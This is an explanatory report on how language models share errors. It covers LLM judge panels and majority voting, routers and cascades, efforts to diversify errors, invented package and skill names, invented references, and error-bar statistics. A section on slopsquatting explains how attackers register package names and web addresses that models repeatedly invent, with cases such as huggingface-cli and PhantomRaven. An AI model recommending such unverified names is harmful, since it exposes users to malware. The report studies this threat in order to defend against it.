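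In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. One hundred people had already labelled each item, and their most common label served as the answer key. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, about a third each from those with low, moderate and high disagreement among the labellers. Every judge answered at temperature 0.

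The judges' error rates on MNLI ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average error correlation (φ) between pairs was 0.39. The effective-sample-size formula for repeated answers also works for a panel, with the average φ in place of ρ:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, or 5.1%. If they had erred independently at the same rates, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item in the set.

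The majority vote matched the key on 72.0% of items. The average judge scored 67.5%, so voting was better than picking a judge at random, but the best judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone, which is well within the margin of error of the vote's score. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual tendencies to confuse one label with another, but with independent votes, and that panel scored 94.0%.

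### Disputed items and a disputed key

The answer key records what most annotators chose, which isn't always correct. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, drew 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets. Their figures imply that two random annotators would agree only about 54% of the time on MNLI, compared with 83% on AlphaNLI. On some items in Kohli's samples, the annotators were tied, and the dataset's software broke the tie by the order in which it stored the labels.

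Many of the 51 unanimous failures are therefore not clear errors. Thirty-six came from the most disputed third of the items. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators chose the keyed answer, and across all 51 an average of 35% of annotators chose the same wrong answer as the panel. The 5.1% shouldn't be read as a rate of shared hallucination.

But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to an average φ of about 0.30. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key doesn't come from a vote among annotators, and found an average φ of 0.44.

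When Kohli sampled ten simulated human labels for each MNLI item, they were worth 5.8 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08. The simulation drew each item's labels independently, so that correlation comes entirely from some items being more disputed than others. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation (φ) between models fell from 0.39 to 0.06, close to the human figure. The models must therefore share something besides a tendency to fail where people disagree.

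Kohli concludes that item difficulty explains little of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, only 6.8% on MNLI. But this analysis measures difficulty by human disagreement and sorts items into just three levels. Using ten levels doubled the explained share to 13.5%. An item can also be easy for people and hard for every language model, perhaps because of a word that models tend to misread. The analysis would count the models' failures on such an item as unexplained, although in the theory of shared failure they come from differences in difficulty. The result is good evidence that human disagreement isn't the main source of the correlation, but it can't separate items that are hard for models in general from mistakes that these nine models happen to share.

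### Why effective votes don't predict the vote

The formula behind "two effective votes" describes averages, not majority votes, as it does for repeated answers from one model. A panel of nine that decides by majority may therefore not do about as well as two or three independent judges. Li and colleagues likewise say that their own measures are not bounds on the error of a majority vote.

Groups of models worth the same number of votes can have very different majority error rates, as the earlier example of three models shows. Each pair had a φ of 0.25, so the three models were worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or exactly two votes. The majority could still be wrong on anywhere from 8% to 24% of the questions, depending on how the models' errors overlapped.

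Li and colleagues tested a much larger and newer panel of 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The results from this panel and the nine-judge panel show the same thing in real data.

| Dataset and study | Judges | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, Kohli | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| MNLI, Li and colleagues | 32 | 1.97 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
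| SNLI, Kohli | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| SNLI, Li and colleagues | 32 | 2.23 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI, Kohli | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| AlphaNLI, Li and colleagues | 32 | 2.00 | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| RewardBench, Kohli | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On SNLI, the larger panel had slightly fewer effective votes than the smaller one, but its vote beat its best member by 1.2 points, while the smaller panel's vote trailed its own best member by 6.5 points. The effective vote counts are all close to 2, and we can't tell from them which panels will do well.

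Picking the best judge also requires graded examples, and picking it on the same items used for the comparison slightly inflates its score. That could explain gaps of half a point, but not the 6.5-point loss on SNLI.

Even with newer models and a panel more than three times as large, the 32 models still failed together far more often than independent errors would predict. All of them missed the keyed answer on 38 MNLI items, eight SNLI items and four AlphaNLI items, whereas multiplying their individual error rates predicts far fewer than one such item on each dataset.

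Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel's split of votes matches the split among people, a question for which averages are appropriate. If 60% of annotators say "implies" and 40% say "neither", a good panel would divide in the same proportions. The 32 judges matched the human split as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of about 0.1 of a person at most. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a slightly different panel of 32 did only as well as 1.5 people. A team that wants to know how divided opinion is would therefore learn more from four human raters than from any of these panels.

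### A panel that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful panel. The Amazon researchers needed to check labels on 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. Each label indicates whether a listing's text supports, contradicts or doesn't settle a claim about the product. For example, text that describes a laptop stand with a silver finish supports the claim that the stand is silver, contradicts the claim that it is black and doesn't settle a claim about its weight.

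Seven models each judged every listing under three different prompts, which made 21 judge configurations. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, only slightly more than Kohli's nine judges were. Yet the majority vote was right on 95% of listings, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

Scarinci and colleagues built the answer key in a way that favours the panel. The program that generated the listings had given each one a label, and if the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without a human check. This settled 88.9% of the key, and an expert decided the other 1,416 listings. Where there was no human check, the panel is right by definition, so any single judge that disagreed with its majority is counted as wrong.

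An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, this implies that about 2.1% of the whole answer key is wrong in the panel's favour, so the panel's true accuracy is closer to 93%. Correcting the key also changes the best judge's score, which falls wherever the judge made the same mistake as the panel and rises wherever it was right and the panel was wrong. To match the panel, the judge would need to have been right on about three quarters of the mislabelled listings, assuming it made the panel's mistake on the rest. That seems unlikely for a judge whose errors are correlated with the panel's, so the panel probably did beat its best member, but by less than the reported three points.

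These results are compatible with Kohli's. Both teams found panels worth two to three effective votes, and they differ on whether the majority beats the best judge, which the effective vote count doesn't determine. The difference may arise because a product listing usually contains the answer, so a mistake is more likely to be an oversight that other judges don't repeat. But the panel also lost to the best judge on RewardBench, where the answer key doesn't depend on majority opinion, so a clear key isn't enough to make voting work.

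### Weaker members can outvote the best one

When three models answer a yes-or-no question, the majority vote differs from the best model's answer only if the other two both disagree with it. Voting is therefore more accurate than the best model only if the other two outvote it on more questions it got wrong than questions it got right.

Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 75% of the time, and all three err independently. The vote corrects the best model when it is wrong and the other two are right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 5.6% of questions. It loses the best model's correct answer when the other two are both wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25, also 5.6% of questions. The vote is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as the best model alone. If the weaker two were each right only 70% of the time, the vote would fall to 86.8%.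 A mixed panel can therefore do worse than its best member even when their errors are independent.

Chen measured this on all 455 possible groups of three from 15 recent models. On MMLU-Pro, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the best model in the group. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, where the models were closer to the maximum score, the gap was 2 points. Chen could not establish whether groups with less correlated errors did better, because differences between individual models were large enough to hide any such effect. Diversity alone is a poor reason to add a model much weaker than the others.

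The Colombian law benchmark fits this pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions at temperature 0, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the weakest answered 57.7% correctly. The 15-model vote scored 84.3%, which is about 19 fewer correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro gave alone. With accuracies that far apart, we would expect the vote to score somewhat below the best model even if the models' errors were independent.

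At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this figure doesn't measure how often a model knew the answer or how much a better way of choosing among the answers could help. The real models were not guessing at random, but 15 models that did so among four options would include a right answer on 98.7% of questions. The multiple-choice scores also don't carry over to ordinary legal questions. When the same models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half the legal provisions they cited were correct.

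### Sending each question to one model

A router chooses a single model for each question, so wrong models can't outvote a correct one. Chen calculated what a perfect router could gain with 15 models. On the mixture of easier benchmarks, it would raise accuracy from the best model's 92.3% to 96.7%, and on MMLU-Pro from 85.0% to 97.0%. The remaining errors are on questions that every model gets wrong.

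Real routers captured almost none of the gain. Chen tested four on the easier mixture:

| How the router chose | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| A stronger classifier predicting whether each model would be right | −9% |
| A classifier predicting the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a short description of each model | 0% |

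A negative figure means the router did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the best model, so it did no better or worse. The simple classifier's 9% could be luck, since its 95% interval runs from −67% to 50%.

Chen's explanation is that when good models disagree, the wording of a question is little help in predicting which one will be right. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the mixture had only 480 questions and the best model was wrong on fewer than 40, which gives a classifier very few examples to learn from. Chen did not train a router on MMLU-Pro, where the possible gain was nearly three times as large.

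A cascade has more information to use, because it calls a second model only after the first has answered, and only if needed. In Chen's test, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the five answers didn't agree well enough. On questions held back from tuning, this was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on the same proportion of questions at random. The advantage depended on how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. When Chen added noise to the agreement scores until they were almost useless, the advantage fell from about 12 points to about 1.

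The cascade's benefit was a lower cost per right answer than using Claude Opus 4.8 alone, for accuracy targets between GPT-5-nano's level and Claude Opus 4.8's. But it misses self-consistent errors, because if GPT-5-nano gives the same wrong answer five times, the cascade never sends the question to the stronger model.

### Attempts to make errors less alike

If shared errors limit a panel, the obvious remedy is to make its members fail on different items. Kohli first tried the easiest changes, rerunning all nine judges on the same MNLI items under different conditions.

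| Condition | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 0 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 | 69.2% |

None of the prompt changes reduced the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Reasoning may instead have removed some of the random slips that had made the judges differ. Every judge received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show how giving each judge a different prompt would affect the correlation.

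Scarinci and colleagues gave each model several prompts, but the benefit was small. One model with one prompt scored 88.0% on average, and the same model voting across three prompts scored 89.9%. Three different models with one prompt each, which also produce three responses per question, reached 91.8%. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for one model and 0.34 between models.

Li and colleagues changed the order in which judges saw the options. They replaced one judge's answers at a time with its answers to the reordered version, then checked whether its errors had become less similar to the other judges' errors. Random changes at the same rate would have reduced the similarity in all 91 comparisons, but it rose in 37 of them. When a judge changed its answer, it tended to switch to one that other judges also gave.

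Choosing models from different companies helped little in Kohli's panel. The average φ was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine judges. These results differ less from the product-listing results than they appear to, because Scarinci and colleagues used only one model per company. Their 0.53 is for one model under different prompts, while Kohli's 0.44 is for two models from the same company.

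Changing how the votes were weighted didn't help much either. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy, which improved the MNLI result by 0.2 points. Another method, devised by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. When judges share mistakes, their agreement can make this method overestimate their reliability. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

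Picking members for how they work together looks more promising. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each dataset, then replaced at most two of them to look for a panel that was both more varied and more accurate. They found one in all eight cases. On SNLI, for example, they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, the most accurate and fourth most accurate judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last of the 32. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. This agrees with the proof by Turkmen and colleagues that a weaker model can add more to a group than another strong one that makes the same mistakes.

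Across the eight cases, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but these gains are probably overstated because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. With seven judges there were 6,475 possible replacements, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. When the researchers repeated the search on the full datasets with six different models in the pool, the gains were only 0.03 to 0.26 points. A developer using this method should choose the panel on one set of questions and test it on another.

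All of these methods work with finished models, but *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025) changes the training. Its method adds several small sets of weights that process the same text in parallel streams within one model, and a penalty during training discourages the streams from producing similar internal representations. The reasoning, as with effective sample size, is that the correlation between streams, r, limits how much extra streams can help, so further gains require lowering r. The paper reports that the method reduces hallucinations without harming general accuracy. But r here measures correlation between representations inside one model, not between records of right and wrong answers. A lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the remaining errors are spread more evenly over questions, or that another model would catch them.

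Kohli estimates that halving the average φ from 0.39 to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2 and recover roughly half the accuracy lost to correlation. The increase in effective votes follows from the formula, but the accuracy estimate is a guess because accuracy depends on which errors would disappear.

### When combining models helps

A vote does best when its members are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen tested both conditions together on MMLU-Pro, using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Chen compared a vote among three different models with a vote among three samples from the best model. The average correlation between errors (φ) was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for samples from the same model.

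The mixed vote won by 2.7 points on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the samples, and the mixed vote won every time, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky division, but it might not hold for other questions, because all 60 comparisons used the same ones. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike (φ of 0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen considers the effect supported in one setting but not established.

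The best and worst of the six models differed by 12.5 points in accuracy, which makes the mixed vote's success more impressive, since a weak member should have held it back. But the baseline was weak, because three samples from one model, with a φ of 0.80, add little to a single answer. The test therefore shows that a vote works better with different models than with repeated samples from the best one. It doesn't contradict the losses in the 455 groups, where the accuracies were often much further apart.

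Neither condition is necessary if a check outside the panel, such as running code against tests or asking a human expert, can identify a right answer. In the product-listing study, the panel disagreed with the original label on 1,416 listings. The original label was wrong on about two thirds of them, so disagreement was a good reason to look again. But the panel's answer was right on only 786, or 56%. An expert settled the disagreements, and Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the labels' accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.9%. Accepting the panel's majority everywhere would have raised it to only about 93%.

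The expert had to review only 11% of the listings, and the model calls for the whole dataset cost $290.50. Nearly all the remaining errors should be in the other 89%, where the panel agreed with the original label and no one checked the answer.

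## Observations from use: invented software packages and references

When models make the same error, comparing their answers won't reveal it, but an outside check can. That check is easy for invented software packages. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. A program can detect this by looking up the name, so researchers can count very large numbers of these hallucinations and see which ones recur.

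### How often an invented name comes back

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half the prompts were questions programmers had asked on Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package didn't exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%.

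The researchers then took 500 Python prompts that had already led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times, using four models. The same invented name reappeared in all ten runs 43% of the time and in none of them 39% of the time. It reappeared at least twice in 58% of cases, so very few names reappeared just once.

These percentages imply an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8 for whether the name returned. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier values of ρ, because it measures repetition of one particular wrong answer and covers only prompts that had already produced it. The names that returned every time resemble self-consistent errors. The names that never returned may be less random than they look, because a name with a 5% chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all ten runs 60% of the time.

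Many invented names seem to be the model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling. When Spracklen and colleagues prevented the models from choosing unlikely tokens, the share of invented names rose by about one percentage point. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python tasks and found that 24.7% of package names were invented under ordinary sampling and 19.3% when the models always chose the most probable token. Counting the modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the 24.7% figure to 32.3%, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

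### Names that several models invent

In Spracklen and colleagues' data, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, and the other 19% came from two or more. The 19% figure probably understates how much the models have in common, because the average invented name appeared only about twice across both languages, and a name that appears once can't have come from two models.

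Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't update the 43% figure, but it does show how many invented names the models share. The second row below and the averages are calculated from Churilov's totals.

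| | Distinct names | Times mentioned | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

Fewer than 5% of the invented names appeared in all five models' answers, but those names made up 42% of the mentions. Some of this concentration is inevitable, because a name that comes up often has more chances to appear in every model's answers. The models also didn't necessarily invent a shared name in response to the same question. The table therefore shows that errors cluster on certain names, but it doesn't show whether they cluster on certain questions.

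An earlier version of the study exaggerated the overlap between models because Churilov had counted some correct names as inventions. The name a programmer uses in code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, the package scikit-image is called skimage in code. These miscounted names made up 26 of the 121 Python names (21%) that all five models had apparently invented, but only about 1% of the other Python names. Faulty answer keys similarly exaggerate the overlap between models' errors on benchmarks.

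Models also invent "skills", small sets of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a task. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 15,000 prompts to 12 combinations of models and software, all of which invented skill names. Of the 5,669 invented names, 410 (about 7%) came from two or more combinations, and these made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations. In a repeat test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times in ten. This measure differs slightly from that of Spracklen and colleagues because the most common name is selected after the test, which makes repetition look more frequent.

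Other inventions depend strongly on the question. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the addresses of projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Each address includes the project owner's name, which users often leave out of their requests. The models got the owner wrong about 92% of the time for ten recent projects and about 1% of the time for five well-known older ones. This fits the explanation that models fail on facts that were rare in their training text.

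But some models gave the same wrong address in more than 90% of runs, whereas guesses about birthdays are scattered. A likely reason is that names follow conventions, which can make one wrong name much more probable than the others even when a model hasn't learned the right one.

### Demonstrations and attacks

Invented package names become a security problem when they recur. Suppose 1,000 programmers ask a question and the model invents a package name for 200 of them. An attacker who registers one invented name can reach only one programmer if the names all differ, but can reach all 200 if the model repeats the same name. Registering such a name in advance is called slopsquatting, a term that Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

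In one of the two best-known cases, both harmless demonstrations, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly suggested in place of the real one. The security company Aikido says the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

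In January 2026, Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the package name react-codeshift, apparently a blend of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod. References to the name had reached 237 GitHub projects, partly because people had copied existing projects, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). We can't tell from either case how often models invented the name independently, because a single invention can spread through copied instructions and nobody knows how many users asked a question that could have produced it.

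There have also been real attacks, though it is harder to show that the attackers got the names from a model. Root.cz reports that the company Koi Security linked the package names in PhantomRaven, a malicious campaign it described in October 2025, to slopsquatting. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* describes a similar case, in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that several models kept giving the same unregistered web address for a postal service's marketplace. Attackers registered it 23 days later and used it to steal payment details. They may have found the address by questioning a model, but it was plausible enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

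Individual cases can't show how common such attacks are, because security companies choose which cases to publish and often sell protection against the attacks. Churilov's data are more useful because they include the names that nobody registered. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed it.

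Churilov had accidentally left the list of names shared by all five models online for six months, which made it possible to check whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, compared with two of the 101 similar unpublished names. The test was too small to detect any increase in the registration rate smaller than a rise from about 1% to 10%.

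These results could also become outdated quickly. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a different model during or shortly after Churilov's test. The next update may eliminate a name that recurs today and introduce another.

### Checks that don't share the model's errors

A registry lookup can expose an unregistered name even if a model repeats it ten times out of ten or five different models suggest it, because the result doesn't depend on what the models learned. Spracklen and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested could tell real packages from their own inventions more than 75% of the time, but Yuan and colleagues found that a model asked to verify skill names was right 51% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

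The lookup has to check whether the skill itself exists, however. Yuan and colleagues' agents could search the web, but a search for an invented skill called "visual-studio-code" finds many pages about the real program of that name, none of which shows that there is a skill with that name.

A package name can exist in the right registry but belong to a different package from the one the user needs. For example, a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may recommend tabula. The right package is tabula-py. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that PyPI has an unrelated package called tabula, last updated in 2012. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to flag 179 suspicious names in the output of coding models that run on a user's own computer, and about half of those names existed on PyPI.

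Slopsquatting also removes the independence from the model that makes a registry lookup useful. Once an attacker registers an invented name that the model keeps suggesting, the lookup will find it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider a plain registry check an ineffective defence. They think a curated list of trusted packages would work better, although someone has to keep it up to date. A team can review each package once, pin it to an exact version, and allow only approved packages to be installed. A newly suggested package then needs a person's approval even if it exists in the registry.

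A model that invents fewer names doesn't necessarily choose the right ones. When Yuan and colleagues gave models real skill names to choose from, the share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best system named the correct skill only about one time in six, and it avoided errors mostly by returning nothing.

### Invented references

Language models also invent academic references, but there is little evidence about whether the same false reference recurs. In the most direct test, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and ran each prompt three times. A program then searched for the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases.

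| How often a title appeared | Share matching a real publication |
|---|---|
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of a model's runs | 88.9% |

Repetition is therefore a fairly good sign that a reference is real, whereas an invented package name often recurs every time. Naser concludes that false references vary from run to run while real ones are stable. However, the percentages are shares of repeated titles, so they don't show how many false references recur. If half of all titles had been repeated within a model, about 13% of the unmatched titles would have been repeated.

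Even the repeated titles without a match may have been real papers with some details wrong. Naser required a close match, and 58% of the references that failed this test resembled a real publication enough to be classed as probably real. A model with web search checked 75 of these probable matches and classified 71 as genuine.

The difference from packages may arise because a package name is a single short string, while a reference is longer and combines authors, a title, a journal and a year. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes false references that recombine real-sounding surnames from a field or slightly reword a real paper's title. A model could make essentially the same mistake in every run but change a word in the title, and a comparison of exact titles would miss the repetition.

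Other studies add little. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Ram in which four Llama models changed their references considerably between turns of a conversation on the same topic. This fits Naser's conclusion, but later turns in a conversation aren't independent attempts. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references from each model on just 50 topics and treated every reference as a separate example, which ignores clustering by topic.

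False references reach published work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study that found nearly 300 papers with at least one. That count doesn't show whether the same false reference appears in several papers, and it excludes false references that authors or reviewers caught before publication.

Looking up a reference can reveal that it was invented, whether or not the same invention recurs. But a reference's absence from a database is weaker evidence of invention than a package's absence from a registry. Naser's checking model searched the web for 75 references that did not have even a loose match in the databases, and found that eight were real.

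## Estimating the error that remains

A program can look up every package name in a registry, but most answers need a person to check them. Developers therefore have to use a sample to estimate the residual error, which is the error that remains after voting, filtering or checking. If they ignore clustering, the estimate will usually be too low or seem more certain than it is.

### Error bars for repeated questions

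Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions ten times each, and 10% of the 2,000 answers are wrong. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the standard error is √5.5 times as large, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval for the error rate then widens from 8.7%–11.3% to 6.9%–13.1%.

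| What the developer collects | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, one answer each | 2.1 |
| 200 questions, ten answers each | 1.6 |
| 200 questions, unlimited answers | 1.5 |
| 2,000 questions, one answer each | 0.67 |

The developer doesn't need to know ρ to get this right. With the same number of answers to every question, it is enough to calculate each question's error rate and treat the 200 rates as 200 independent measurements. For groups of any size, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

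clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1/T²) × Σ(xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m)

Here T is the total number of answers, m is the overall error rate, and x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same group. When m is 10%, a pair of wrong answers adds 0.81 to the sum, a pair of right ones adds 0.01, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.09. These contributions cancel on average if the answers are independent. If wrong answers cluster on the same questions, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

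A group can be larger than one question. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and some multilingual tests translate each question into many languages. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for the reading test DROP, 1.88 times for the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, and 1.10 times for the reading test RACE-H. If a developer also samples each question in a reading test several times, the passage is still the right group to use, because it includes all the answers to all its questions.

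Bootstrapping is an alternative that also works for complicated scores. A program draws whole questions at random, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for it. In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed tested several versions of the method on simulated data with 200 questions, five answers to each, and a true accuracy of 70%. Drawing whole questions gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Redrawing the answers within each question as well made the intervals about 30% too wide.

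Another version replaced each set of five answers with the most common one, and its intervals never contained the true accuracy of a single answer. The method was measuring the accuracy of the majority vote, which was higher in this simulation. A developer has to decide whether to report the error rate of one answer or of the vote, and use that rate throughout.

The best number of answers per question depends on costs. If writing and labelling a new question costs c times as much as collecting and grading another answer, the standard error for a fixed budget is smallest with about

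√[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

answers per question. With c at 25, that means five answers when ρ is 0.5 and one or two when ρ is 0.9. Indeed suggests starting with three or five. In its own test on MMLU-Pro, which compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.9, so a small pilot is worth running first.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. If error rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every rate below one half becomes 0 and every rate above it becomes 1, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. The average can also change. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to two thirds, the overall error rate falls from 33% to 25% at temperature 0, so the score no longer measures the error rate at the temperature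 users will actually get.

Shared failures make it easier to compare models. Suppose two models each get 20% of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with an error correlation (φ) of 0.25. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. If we subtract the scores question by question, as Miller recommends, the standard error falls to 1.5 points because the shared difficulty cancels out.

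### When no answer is wrong

These methods fail if a test finds no errors. The standard error is then zero, with or without clustering, and a bootstrap can only resample right answers. More generally, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual normal approximation tends to give error bars that are much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

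We can instead ask how high the error rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If a model has an error rate p and answers N independent questions, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

For 3,000 clean answers to different questions, the limit is 0.1%. Ten clean answers to each of 300 questions also make 3,000, but if the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the last nine answers to each question add no information, and the limit is about 1%. Between these extremes, the limit depends on ρ. The following limits are for error rates that follow a beta distribution.

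| ρ | Upper limit from ten clean answers to each of 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.34% |
| 0.9 | 0.77% |
| Close to 1 | 0.99% |

A clean result contains no information about ρ, so the developer can't tell which row applies. The 1% limit is safe in every case, because a question with error rate θ produces ten right answers with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰, which is never more than 1 − θ. The average chance of ten right answers across the questions is therefore at most 1 − p, whatever the distribution of θ. A developer with no other evidence about ρ should calculate the limit from the number of questions rather than the number of answers.

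Questions can also share a source. If 3,000 questions come from 300 documents, and a model that misreads a document gets every question from it wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is again about 1%. This limit applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Showing that an error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent questions with no errors.

### What agreement is worth

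Kohli's nine judges all chose the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. That label was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, about 68%, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

Bayes' theorem explains the predicted figure. To keep the calculation simple, suppose there are only two labels and both are equally likely before anyone votes. A judge chooses the right label 68% of the time and the wrong one 32% of the time, so each vote for a label multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. Nine independent votes multiply the odds by

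2.125⁹ ≈ 884

The label is therefore right with probability 884/885, or 99.89%. The figure is higher with MNLI's three labels because independent judges who are wrong can choose different wrong labels.

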